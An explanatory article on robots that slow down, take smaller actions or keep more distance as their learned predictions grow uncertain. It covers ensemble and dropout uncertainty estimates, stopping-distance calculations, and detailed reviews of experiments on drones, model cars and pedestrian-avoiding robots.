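# Uncertainty-scaled caution: robots that slow down, take smaller actions or keep more distance when their predictions grow unreliable

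## How a robot can be more careful without changing its policy

Uncertainty-scaled caution makes a robot move more carefully as its predictions become less reliable. Many robots now steer by a learned policy, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. The network produces a movement for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data (an out-of-distribution input). If the robot also computes how reliable its predictions are at each moment, it can use that number to set how fast it drives, how far it moves before looking again, or how much room it leaves around an obstacle. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues described an early version in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), in which a drone and a model car learned to avoid obstacles by first hitting them slowly.

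### Easing off and handing over

Engineers can use an uncertainty estimate in two broad ways. In a graded response, the robot's behaviour changes gradually as the estimated uncertainty grows, and the same policy stays in control. A fallback switch changes nothing until the estimate crosses a threshold, then transfers control to a different controller or stops the robot.

In *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC*, Saad Saoud and Ayyash (2026) simulated a clear example of a switch. An electric car approaches a traffic light under a controller that saves energy by timing the arrival for green. A monitor compares the car's estimate of its own position with satellite and laser readings, adds penalties for conflicting signal timings or risky traffic, and combines these into a trust score between 0 and 1. The energy-saving controller drives the car when the score is 0.45 or above. Below 0.45, the car brakes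 at 2.5 m/s² instead. By their formula, a score of 0.45 corresponds to about 12 metres of disagreement between the position readings, so the energy-saving controller is still driving at 11 metres, but the car brakes to a halt at 13. A graded response would have begun slowing the car well before 12 metres.

Kahn and colleagues had two objections to switching to a safety controller. Someone has to design a controller that can recover from arbitrary unsafe situations, and the trained detector that triggers it may classify a dangerous scene as safe because the scene is new. Robots can also be too cautious. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that robots built only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that people cannot work with them.

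A robot can combine slowing with stopping. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The robot arm runs at full speed while that person is beyond an outer boundary, slows in proportion as they approach an inner one, and stops once they cross it. If the boundaries were at 3 metres and 1 metre, the arm would run at half speed when the person was 2 metres away. Like uncertainty-scaled caution, this response is graded, but it depends only on the measured distance and not on how uncertain that distance is.

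A graded response can take three forms. The robot can lower its speed. It can take smaller actions. For example, an arm reaching for a cup might carry out two centimetres of the planned motion instead of ten, then take a new picture and plan again. Or it can widen its safety margin, the extra distance it keeps from obstacles or people beyond what the best prediction requires. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend taking uncertainty into account when setting margins, clearance and speed. They also ask for trials that check whether the robot drops unnecessary caution once the uncertainty resolves. Such trials would reveal a robot that slows down and never speeds up again.

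### How a margin turns into a speed

Speed matters twice over, for whether a robot hits something and for how hard. Before its brakes act, a robot moving at speed v covers v·t metres, where t is its reaction time. Braking at deceleration a takes another v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

Doubling the speed doubles the first part and quadruples the second. It also quadruples the kinetic energy that a collision can release, which is ½mv² for a robot of mass m moving at speed v.

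A wheeled robot with a reaction time t of 0.3 seconds, a braking deceleration a of 4 m/s² and a clear view d of 5 metres can stop in time from a speed of at most −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad), or about 5.2 m/s. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) caps a self-driving car's speed with the simpler formula √(2ad), after subtracting a buffer from the distance. Without the buffer, that formula would allow this robot 6.3 m/s, so accounting for the 0.3-second delay lowers the limit by more than 1 m/s. The delay has to include the age of the image as well as computing time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that checks a corridor, finds it clear, and sets off after a person has stepped in.

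The 5-metre distance is an estimate and may be wrong. As a simple precaution, the robot can subtract two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the error). If the errors follow a bell curve, the true distance will be shorter than the reduced figure in only about 2 percent of cases.

| Standard deviation of the distance estimate | Distance left after the margin | Highest safe speed | Kinetic energy compared with no margin |
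|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 5 m | 5.2 m/s | 100% |
| 0.5 m | 4 m | 4.6 m/s | 77% |
| 1.5 m | 2 m | 3.0 m/s | 32% |
| 2.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0% |

The best guess is 5 metres in every row, and the robot may be steering the same course in each. Only the spread of the guess differs, and the formula converts that spread into a speed. In the last row the margin takes up the whole view and the robot stands still, so a graded response can end in a stop without any switch.

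Industrial safety engineering also includes uncertainty in its safety margins. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the protective distance around each link of a robot arm depends on the speeds of the person and the robot, the reaction and stopping times, the braking distance, a fixed allowance, and the position uncertainties of the robot and the sensor. The distance grows with the arm's speed. Production took 11 percent longer than it would have without safety interventions.

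### Where the standard deviation comes from

A robot's error can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the world, such as whether a pedestrian at a kerb will step out or wait, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data that more data of the right kind would fill, as when the network has never processed a picture of a glass door. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering. The names come from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) cautions that the border between the two can shift. A coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's exact motion,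 which makes the outcome partly predictable, so what counts as chance depends on the model.

A robot that gathers data while driving slowly through an unfamiliar place can later drive faster there, because its epistemic uncertainty shrinks. It will still have to be careful around the pedestrian at the kerb, because more data won't remove the uncertainty about what the pedestrian will do.

Engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They draw several new datasets at random from the original, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and train a separate network on each. Kahn and colleagues explain that this works because the networks agree where the data are dense and disagree where they are sparse. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to an obstacle. In a familiar corridor they output 4.3, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.7 metres. In front of an unfamiliar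 object they output 2.9, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 7.1 metres. Both sets average 5.0 metres, but the standard deviation is 0.5 metres in the corridor and 1.5 metres at the object, so the table above gives a speed of 4.6 m/s in the corridor and 3.0 m/s at the object.

If each network also outputs an estimate of the noise, the total variance is the average of the variances the networks output (the aleatoric estimate) plus the variance of their mean predictions (the epistemic estimate). Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) give this standard split in *Position*. With sensor noise of 0.3 metres, the unfamiliar object has a total variance of 0.09 + 2.25 = 2.34. More training data could shrink the 2.25 but not the 0.09.

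Training and running many networks takes a lot of computation, which is a problem for a robot that has to decide several times a second. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software runs the same input through it many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues, who combined dropout with an ensemble, note that dropout on its own underestimates uncertainty. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found a worse problem when they trained small networks on points from a curve with the middle stretch left out. Two classical statistical methods gave wider error bands in the gap, as they should, but the dropout band stayed about as wide there as anywhere else. Pooling dropout networks that had started from different random settings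 restored much of the widening, but this meant training an ensemble again. These were toy problems, but a gap in the training data is exactly where a robot would need to slow down.

In image-recognition benchmarks run with *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, an ensemble clearly beat a single network at flagging pictures far from the training data. But the members of an ensemble can all make the same error. Jiménez and colleagues show an ensemble whose members all miss the same steep part of a curve because the training procedure favours smooth answers. Since the members agree, the epistemic estimate stays low and the error is mistaken for noise.

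No single method is best for every purpose. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen and found that some ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on another. A method's success at detecting unusual images is therefore weak evidence that its score will be useful for deciding when a robot should brake.

### Planning with a number that may be wrong

Many of these systems use model predictive control (MPC) to adjust the robot's actions to uncertainty. The controller predicts where each of several short action sequences would lead and adds up penalties for lost progress, energy use and the chance of a collision. It picks the sequence with the lowest total, carries out only the first action, then takes a new observation and plans again. The chance of a collision may come from a collision prediction model, a network that gives the probability that a planned sequence ends in one. To make the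 robot cautious, engineers add a penalty for uncertainty. When the ensemble's members agree, this penalty is small and the controller picks the fast plan. When they disagree, the fast plan's total rises above that of a slower plan, so the controller picks the slower one, though the planner and its goal haven't changed.

The designer chooses how large the penalty should be. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls such a penalty "a planning preference, not a calibrated success probability". Calibration is how well stated uncertainty matches actual errors. A well-calibrated robot completes about 80 percent of the tasks on which its confidence is 80 percent. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found miscalibrated confidence in models that turn images and instructions in everyday language into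 motor commands.

In the worked example, a network that understates its uncertainty can cause a collision. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1.5 metres but the network outputs 0.5. The robot drives at 4.6 m/s because it calculates that it has at least 4 metres of room. If the obstacle is actually 2 metres away, the robot barely begins to brake before hitting it at about 4 m/s. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a direct check in which the system predicts a lower bound on the safety margin for each action, and trials measure how often the real margin falls below it. A bound meant to fail at most 5 percent of the time should fail no more often than that. If no action has a bound above zero, they want the robot to use a defined fallback.

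### What has to be true for caution to help

The whole idea rests on two conditions: uncertainty must rise before the failure, and the cautious action must really be safer.

Timing is the more demanding of the two. The example robot needs nearly a second and a half to stop from 4.6 m/s, so a warning any later than that can soften a collision but not prevent it. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) plots an uncertainty score for a robot carrying a pitcher. The score stays low through the reach and the grasp, then rises sharply when the pitcher slips from the gripper. That rise is useful for detecting the failure, but it comes too late to make the robot grip more carefully.

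*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in OpenVLA, an open model that controls robot arms. In failing runs, the model's uncertainty was low most of the time and spiked briefly near the onset of failure, but successful runs had harmless spikes too. On long simulated tasks, average uncertainty was higher for a failed run than for a successful one in only 47 percent of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Scoring each run by its most uncertain short window recovered some of the signal that averaging had hidden, once the score also gave extra weight to jerky motion and the most critical directions of movement.

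Some failures may not raise the robot's estimated uncertainty. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a hypothetical robot whose camera mount has shifted after a knock, so that an obstacle appears farther from the planned path than it is. Every network that uses the camera would receive the same misleading images, so the networks might not disagree. A separate proximity sensor without this fault could detect the error.

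Slowing down is usually safer for a wheeled robot on flat ground, but less reliably so for other machines. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calculates how far away an obstacle must be when it first comes into view for the robot to avoid it. For a robot that can brake, this is roughly its braking distance. For a vehicle that cannot stop, it depends on the tightest turn the vehicle can make. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it halts, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on the point in the stride at which the command arrives. The safety standard applied there assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres to the required distance. Keeping more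 distance can also backfire, because in a narrow corridor a robot that moves away from an obstacle on one side gets closer to whatever is on the other.

### Why the comparison needs an equally cautious robot

If a robot crashes less violently with uncertainty-scaled caution than without it, that is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimate helps, because any slower robot tends to crash less hard. Cutting speed by a fifth everywhere cuts kinetic energy by 36 percent and requires no uncertainty estimate. Kahn and colleagues raised this problem with their own method and addressed it with a constant-caution baseline, a comparison system that is equally cautious everywhere. They built it by replacing the uncertainty term with a fixed number and changing nothing else.

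Constant caution is a harder baseline to beat than it may seem. Suppose the example robot drives the familiar half of a route at 4.6 m/s and the unfamiliar half at 3.0 m/s. A robot with constant caution could finish in the same time at a steady 3.6 m/s. It would need 2.7 metres to stop, which is too far where it can count on only 2 metres and leaves more than a metre to spare where it has 4. If the uncertainty estimate is good, the graded robot applies the same amount of caution where it is needed. If the estimate is noise, the graded robot does worse than the steady one, because it is fast and slow at random and, if collisions are equally likely everywhere, carries about 15 percent more kinetic energy into them on average.

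The constant speed used as a baseline therefore has to be reasonable. A baseline that is far too slow is easy to beat on speed, and one that is far too fast is easy to beat on safety, so a fair test tries several settings or matches the two robots' average speeds. Beating a constant speed also doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimate helped, since a robot can learn when to slow down without one. The drone in *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) learned this by trial and error.

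## A drone and a model car that learned by crashing slowly

Two years before Kahn and colleagues' experiments, a model car at MIT could drive fast in places that resembled its training data and carefully everywhere else. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy explain in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2015) that a planner that guarantees safety has to treat any space its laser scanner has not yet covered as a possible obstacle, so it must keep the car slow enough to stop within the space already scanned. In their example, such a planner slows from 4 m/s to 1 m/s before a blind corner. But corridors usually continue around corners, and a planner that has learned this from experience takes a similar turn at 6 m/s.

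### Fast where there is data

The MIT planner learned from roughly 50,000 simulated examples. Each consisted of four numbers about a situation, such as the car's speed and the length of free path straight ahead, and a label for whether a collision had become unavoidable. To rate a new manoeuvre, the planner weights the examples by how closely they resemble the present situation and calculates

P(collision) = (α + Σ kᵢyᵢ) / (α + β + Σ kᵢ).

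Here yᵢ is 1 if the i-th example led to an unavoidable collision and 0 if it did not, and kᵢ is the example's weight. α and β are the numbers of imaginary collisions and imaginary safe passages, which total five and represent the stopping-distance rule. If the car can stop within the free space ahead, α is zero.

Suppose a manoeuvre breaks the rule and all five imaginary cases are collisions. In a corridor, the similar examples might have a total weight of 100 and include two collisions, so the formula gives a collision probability of 7/105, or about 7 percent. In a forest, their total weight might be only 0.1, and the formula gives about 98 percent. The car drives fast in the corridor and keeps to the rule in the forest, with a gradual change between the two.

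In simulated corridors, the car reached every goal without a collision and drove about 80 percent faster than the guaranteed-safe planner. On average it broke the stopping-distance rule by 5.75 metres. The imaginary cases made little difference there, but when corridors opened into forest, for which the planner had no examples, the car succeeded in all 25 trials with them and in 3 without them. On a real course through a laboratory, the learned planner took 11.5 seconds and the guaranteed-safe planner took 23.7. Because the guaranteed-safe planner was equally strict everywhere, these tests already compared the learned planner with constant caution, though of the strictest kind.

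Richter and his co-authors had chosen the four numbers by hand. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) instead used a neural network and a camera. They added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. When the autoencoder marks an image as unlike the training data, the robot reverts to a safe behaviour, so this method is a fallback switch. In familiar surroundings, the robot drove 50 percent faster than the safe behaviour alone would allow. They chose novelty detection because they doubted that ensembles and dropout would give accurate uncertainty estimates for very unfamiliar inputs.

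### Adding a margin to a collision probability

Kahn and colleagues used those two methods. Their collision prediction model takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements and outputs a number f, which is very negative for a safe plan and very positive for a dangerous one. The logistic function, or sigmoid, L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), turns f into a collision probability. For example, L(0) is 0.5 and L(−3) is about 0.05.

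An ensemble with dropout produces many values of f for the same image and plan. An ordinary planner would convert their average, E[f], into a probability and ignore the spread. Kahn and colleagues added a margin for the spread before converting:

P = L(E[f] + λ_STD·√Var[f]).

The term √Var[f] is the standard deviation of the outputs. The engineer chooses λ_STD, which can be zero or larger, to set how much the disagreement counts.

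Adding the margin before the sigmoid matters because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, where large differences between the networks' outputs become small differences in probability. If three networks output −10, −7 and −4, the standard deviation is about 2.4, and with λ_STD at 2 the formula gives a collision probability of about 11 percent. Converting each output first would give probabilities of 0.005, 0.09 and 1.8 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Adding twice that to their average gives about 2 percent.

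The planner multiplies P by a collision cost, λ_COLL·v², which grows with the square of the speed v, as kinetic energy does. It then adds the task cost, a penalty for straying from the speed and direction the engineer asked for. A probable collision at a crawl can therefore add less to the total than an improbable one at full speed. This lets the robot learn from crashes that are slow enough to do little damage.

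The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a robot with a target speed of 1.6 m/s has a task cost of (v − 1.6)² and a probability-weighted collision cost of 2Pv². Their sum is lowest at v = 1.6/(1 + 2P). With E[f] = −3 and λ_STD = 2, the best speed depends on the spread as follows.

| Standard deviation of f | Collision probability P | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.46 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.29 m/s |
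| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 m/s |

The average prediction is the same in every row. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 halves the speed, and a crash at the lower speed releases about a quarter as much energy. Unlike the example, the real system feeds the planned speed into the networks, so each candidate plan has its own P. The networks may agree about a slow plan but disagree about a fast one.

In each round of training, the robot moved using the current networks, added the new images, movements and collisions to its data, and retrained the networks on the enlarged set. In early rounds the networks' predictions differed widely, so the robot moved slowly and its crashes were gentle. As the data accumulated and the predictions grew closer, the same formula allowed higher speeds.

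### Three experiments

Kahn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone, a real drone and a one-tenth-scale model car. All three used small networks with two layers of 40 units. The images were tiny, and the real vehicles used only five networks instead of fifty because they had to decide in real time.

| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
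| Camera image, in pixels | 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 | 32 × 18 |
| Planning horizon | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Candidate plans at each step | 190 | 190 | 49 |
| Networks in the ensemble | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Training in each run | 20 rounds of 20 flights | 5 rounds of 20 flights | 10 rounds of 20 drives |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The simulated drone had to fly forward past a single cylinder 40 centimetres across. With λ_STD at zero, it came close to its target speed by the end of training, but it hit the cylinder at high speed while learning. With λ_STD above zero, it crashed at lower speeds. Raising λ_STD further also slowed learning, and at the largest settings the drone never reached the best performance.

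The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, also had one obstacle to avoid. Each run began with data from the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which had ended in crashes. During training the pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and Kahn and colleagues counted each takeover as a collision. The cautious drone, with λ_STD = 2, had substantially fewer collisions than the one with λ_STD = 0, especially at higher speeds, but took longer to approach the target speed. In one illustrated run, it flew slowly and safely in the first round, flew faster and hit the obstacle in the second, and passed the obstacle at high speed in the third. The collision counts depend partly on the pilot's judgement, and a slow drone gives the pilot more time to see whether it will avoid the obstacle before taking over.

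The model car started without demonstrations and hit things at whatever speed it was going, and switches on its front recorded each impact. Each drive ended at the first collision or after five seconds, so a whole run took about 15 minutes of driving. With λ_STD at 1, the car had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ_STD at zero, and it reached similar speeds. By the end of training, both versions completed almost 70 percent of drives without a collision. The uncertainty term therefore made some training crashes gentler but left the trained car about as likely to crash as one trained without it. The 13 percent difference comes from only two pairs of runs and could easily be chance.

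### Did the uncertainty do the work?

Kahn and colleagues ran their constant-caution baseline in simulation, replacing λ_STD·√Var[f] with a constant, λ_CONST, set to 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The three smaller values did not improve safety and somewhat reduced task performance. A value of 100 made training much safer, but the drone did its task badly. The uncertainty term let the drone gain some safety without giving up most of its performance. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty estimates varied with the drone's surroundings and did not just slow it down everywhere.

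The setting of 100 is a weaker test than it looks. Adding 100 to f makes the collision probability practically 1 for any plan whose average output is above about −95. Clear and blocked paths then have the same probability, so the camera no longer affects which one the drone chooses. Only the penalty on speed remains, which slows the drone but leaves it no means of avoiding the cylinder. A milder form of this effect might explain why the constant of 10 worsened the drone's performance without making it safer.

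A fairer comparison would set the constant to the average size of the uncertainty term. In the worked example above, if spreads of 0.5 and 2 were equally common, that average would be 2.5, and the robot would drive at about 0.9 m/s everywhere. None of the four constants tested was between 1 and 10, and one in that range might have done better.

Even a comparison with a well-chosen constant would leave another explanation open. The uncertainty term varies from scene to scene and also shrinks as training goes on, while a constant does neither, so the comparison can't show which of these changes helps. A drone with no uncertainty estimate could also have its early crashes at low speed if it followed a timetable, flying slowly in the first rounds and a little faster in each later one. In an experiment with one obstacle, this timing may account for much of the benefit. Testing against such a timetable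 would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of adjusting caution to each scene.

Kahn and colleagues also tested whether a larger collision penalty would be enough. Raising λ_COLL with λ_STD at zero did not reduce the drone's crashes in training. The likely reason, judging from the formula, is that λ_COLL multiplies the predicted probability of collision, so raising it has little effect when the networks wrongly put that probability near zero. In the worked example, with P at 0.001, raising the weight from 2 to 20 lowers the best speed only from 1.60 to 1.57 m/s. With the weight at 2, a standard deviation of 3 among the outputs would lower the best speed to about 1.0 m/s.

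This rules out an easy substitute for the uncertainty term, but it hardly tests whether an equally cautious drone would do as well without that term. The higher collision penalty had no significant effect on final performance either, so it may never have made the drone much more careful.

Kahn and colleagues ran both controls only in simulation. On the real drone and the car, they compared the uncertainty term with no added caution, so the real drone might have had fewer collisions just because it flew more slowly. The car offers better evidence on this point because its two versions reached similar speeds, but each setting had only two runs.

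Later researchers have used average speed as a check of this kind. *DUGM-R* (2026) tests a recovery behaviour for a robot that moves among simulated pedestrians. It reports that the behaviour reduced collisions without consistently lowering the robot's average speed on successful trips, so slowing down everywhere is unlikely to explain the reduction. A collision count can be misleading on its own. In the same tests, one conventional planner had fewer collisions than the new system but ran out of time on 61 percent of its trips.

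### The price of careful training

All the crashes in these comparisons happened during training. Kahn and colleagues wanted a robot that could learn from real collisions without breaking, and they measured safety by how often and how fast it crashed while learning. They measured performance after training separately, and the cautious real drone performed worse than the drone with no uncertainty term.

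Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the planner only picks the plan that scores best under its current predictions and doesn't look for better ones, so it can settle on a mediocre way of flying. This could happen because the planned speed is an input to the networks. A drone that always passes the obstacle slowly collects no examples of passing it fast. The networks' predictions for fast plans may then continue to differ from one another, which would keep the drone slow. Kahn and colleagues suggest combining the method with exploration that is optimistic but still careful.

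Their other explanation is that the uncertainty estimates were too high, which would leave the drone too cautious however much it learned. Five networks give only a rough estimate. If their outputs follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from five is typically off by about a third, compared with a tenth for fifty. The estimate can also be too low, which is more dangerous because it lets the robot speed up too soon.

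Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much damage a crash does. A few hard crashes may be acceptable for a small drone in a padded room if it ends up flying better, but a single hard crash could end the experiment for a heavier machine.

Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid real crashes altogether. The examples for the MIT car came from a simulator. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) trains a network to predict clearance, the distance between the robot's path and the nearest obstacle, instead of collision probability. Clearance labels are easier to obtain than collision records, and researchers can also compute them for paths the robot never took.

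### A car in a building it had never seen

In the 2017 experiments, the drone and the car operated in the same place where they had trained, so "unfamiliar" mostly meant "early in training". A robot at work also meets out-of-distribution scenes, which differ from its training data, however many rounds it has trained. Kahn and Levine studied this problem with two other researchers, and their results quantified Richter and Roy's doubt.

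McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, trained networks to predict the time until a collision from images taken by a model car in one building, then tested them on images from another building with different corridors, floors and walls. The car would fall back on human help if the predicted time, minus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation, was under two seconds. For example, with a prediction of 4 seconds and a multiple of 2, the car would carry on if the standard deviation was 0.5 seconds but call for help if it was 1.5 seconds. The researchers scored these decisions on recorded data and assumed that help always came in time.

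A car that constantly calls for help will avert every crash, so a fair comparison has to fix how often it calls. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drives itself 90 percent of the time.

| Source of the warning | Training building | New building |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, no uncertainty estimate | 88.7% | 50.7% |
| Dropout | 91.1% | 56.8% |
| Ensemble | 92.5% | 65.2% |
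| Ensemble with redrawn images | 93.0% | 64.0% |
| Detector of unusual images | 2.9% | 7.6% |

The ensemble prevented only about 4 percentage points more crashes than the single network in the training building, but over 14 points more in the new building, so the uncertainty estimate was more useful in unfamiliar surroundings. However, the ensemble also missed about 35 percent of crashes in the new building, compared with 7.5 percent in the training building. A robot that set its speed by the same kind of estimate might often drive fast towards an obstacle when its networks' predictions were wrong.

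Every method had to give the same share of driving time to the human, so this comparison also controls for the total amount of caution, which the 2017 tests on real vehicles did not. It shows that caution can be better timed when it is based on an ensemble rather than a single network. But the result applies only to calls for help, because a change of speed also alters what the robot sees next, and recorded data can't show that effect.

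McAllister and colleagues hoped to improve the warnings by redrawing each image. They used a variational autoencoder, which can redraw the same picture in several slightly different ways, and trained it on the first building only. Given a corridor with a strange floor, it tends to produce versions with a familiar one. The collision network then receives these versions instead of the original. Its predictions agree if the versions differ only in colour, and the car drives on, but they scatter if an unfamiliar object turns into a different thing in each version, and the car then signals for help. In a simulated test with traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, uncertainty rose when a cone came into view.

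On the real images, the gain from redrawing depended on how often the car could call for help. When the car drove itself only half the time, redrawing raised the share of crashes averted from 82.0 to 88.9 percent for dropout and from 89.6 to 91.4 percent for the ensemble. When it drove itself 90 percent of the time, redrawing made almost no difference for dropout and gave slightly worse results for the ensemble.

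The detector in the last row of the table performed worst. Like Richter and Roy's novelty detector, it flagged images that looked unlike the training images, and it called for help whenever it saw one, regardless of how likely a collision was. A car that stopped at random a tenth of the time would avert roughly a tenth of the crashes, and the detector did slightly worse than that. Almost everything in the new building looks a little unusual, so the strangeness of an image is a poor guide to danger. Richter and Roy's robot instead used novelty to decide when to stop relying on its network and fall back on a safe way of driving that still avoided obstacles.

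### Later comparisons

Several of the later experiments here reuse parts of the 2017 work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), for example, extends its combination of ensembles and dropout to a robot that avoids pedestrians. None of the later experiments here directly repeats the 2017 work with more runs and a better-matched baseline.

The closest comparison is ORACLE, a drone planner that Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues describe in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (2022). It scores each candidate plan by its predicted collision risk plus a multiple of that prediction's standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with and without this uncertainty term, flying each version 20 times among obstacles from its training data and 20 times among new ones. In the flights among new obstacles,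 they also gave the drone false readings of its own speed and turning rate. Neither version crashed among familiar obstacles. Among new ones, the version without the term crashed in all 20 flights and flew for 26 seconds on average, while the version with it crashed in 10 and flew for 63 seconds on average.

The drone kept a fixed target speed of 1.25 m/s, so the improvement came from choosing different directions, not from flying more slowly. The comparison also avoids the problem with the constant in the 2017 controls. ORACLE discards plans that score much worse than the best one, then picks the remaining plan closest to the goal direction. Adding the same number to every plan's score would not change its choices, so the version without uncertainty already serves as a version with a constant penalty.

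The result has two other possible explanations. The full planner also averages many predictions for each plan, and an average can be more accurate than a single prediction even if the planner ignores the spread. It also corrects for both errors in the drone's readings of its own motion and gaps in the network's training. The test introduced both problems at once, so we can't tell from the result which correction prevented the crashes. ORACLE also measures the spread after the sigmoid, which Kahn and colleagues advised against. The estimate was evidently still useful, though measuring the spread before the sigmoid might have worked better.

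The evidence conflicts on which uncertainty estimate to use. McAllister and colleagues got better warnings from ensembles than from dropout. Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues found the reverse for a simulated robot among people in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When they added more people than the robot had trained with, a response triggered by dropout prevented 81 percent of collisions, while one triggered by an ensemble prevented 59 percent. When people walked faster than in training, the figures were 56 and 16 percent. When noise disturbed the robot's own movements, neither prevented more than a few percent. Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds for the two methods by hand, which may have affected the comparison, but Paplhám and colleagues also found that the ranking of uncertainty methods changes with the task.

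In that study, the robot responded by switching to a cautious controller that treats people as one and a half times their real size. Flögel and colleagues considered having it slow down instead, but decided against this because slowing down is not always safe when people are moving fast. The 2017 vehicles had only stationary obstacles to avoid, so approaching more slowly could hardly do harm.

In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) extended collision prediction from one cylinder to dense forest, building on ORACLE and training their networks in simulation. Their drone completed all 15 flights in each of two Finnish forests and 12 of 15 in a third with very dense undergrowth, where an earlier system had completed 5 of 15 comparable flights. Part of its caution is constant, because the network trained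 in a simulator that treated the drone as larger than it is, and so learned to keep extra distance from every branch, familiar or not. Del Col and colleagues say this margin made the system substantially more robust. They also improved the depth images, the steering and the position estimates, and added a separate safety check on the chosen movements, so we can't tell from the completed flights how much the margin contributed.

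## A robot that steers away from what it does not recognise

Pedestrians are harder to avoid than a cylinder because they move, partly in response to the robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), Björn Lütjens, Michael Everett and Jonathan How of MIT adapted the collision prediction model of Kahn and colleagues to moving people. Their simulated robot responds to uncertainty by changing direction instead of speed.

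### A hundred predictions for each heading

At each step the robot, which has no camera, receives the pedestrian's position, velocity and size, and the location of its own goal. A single observation gives little idea of where a person is going, so each collision prediction model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes observations in sequence and carries information from one to the next. The ensemble has five of these networks. For each of 11 possible headings, every network produces 20 dropout samples, giving 100 estimates per heading of the probability P of a collision.

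The model predictive controller picks the heading with the lowest

cost = λ_v·Var(P) + λ_c·E(P) + λ_g·t.

E(P) is the average of the 100 estimates and Var(P) is their variance. The time t is how long the robot would need to reach the goal in a straight line from the end of the manoeuvre. After training, the three weights are 200, 25 and 2.

Here is an illustrative choice between two headings with the same average risk.

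| Heading | Average P | Standard deviation of P | Time to goal | Cost without the variance term | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 s | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| Detour | 0.10 | 0.05 | 7 s | 16.5 | 17.0 |

The variance term makes the robot spend two extra seconds on a route where its networks agree, instead of going straight on. As with the drone planner ORACLE, only differences between the options affect the choice.

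### Why the robot does not slow down

Kahn and colleagues had tied the collision penalty to speed. Lütjens and colleagues left speed out because stopping or slowing is not always safe. Their examples are a highway and an encounter with an adversarial agent, one that is trying to cause a collision. If a car slows from 30 to 20 m/s because of an odd reflection, a car 20 metres behind it that is still travelling at 30 m/s will hit it in two seconds.

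Researchers who prove safety properties of robots mathematically count a robot that is standing still as passively safe. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) also defines "passive friendly safety", which requires a stopped robot to leave moving obstacles enough time and space to avoid it. A cyclist who rides at 5 m/s, takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop. A robot that halts 6 metres ahead in the cyclist's path is passively safe, but the cyclist may still hit it.

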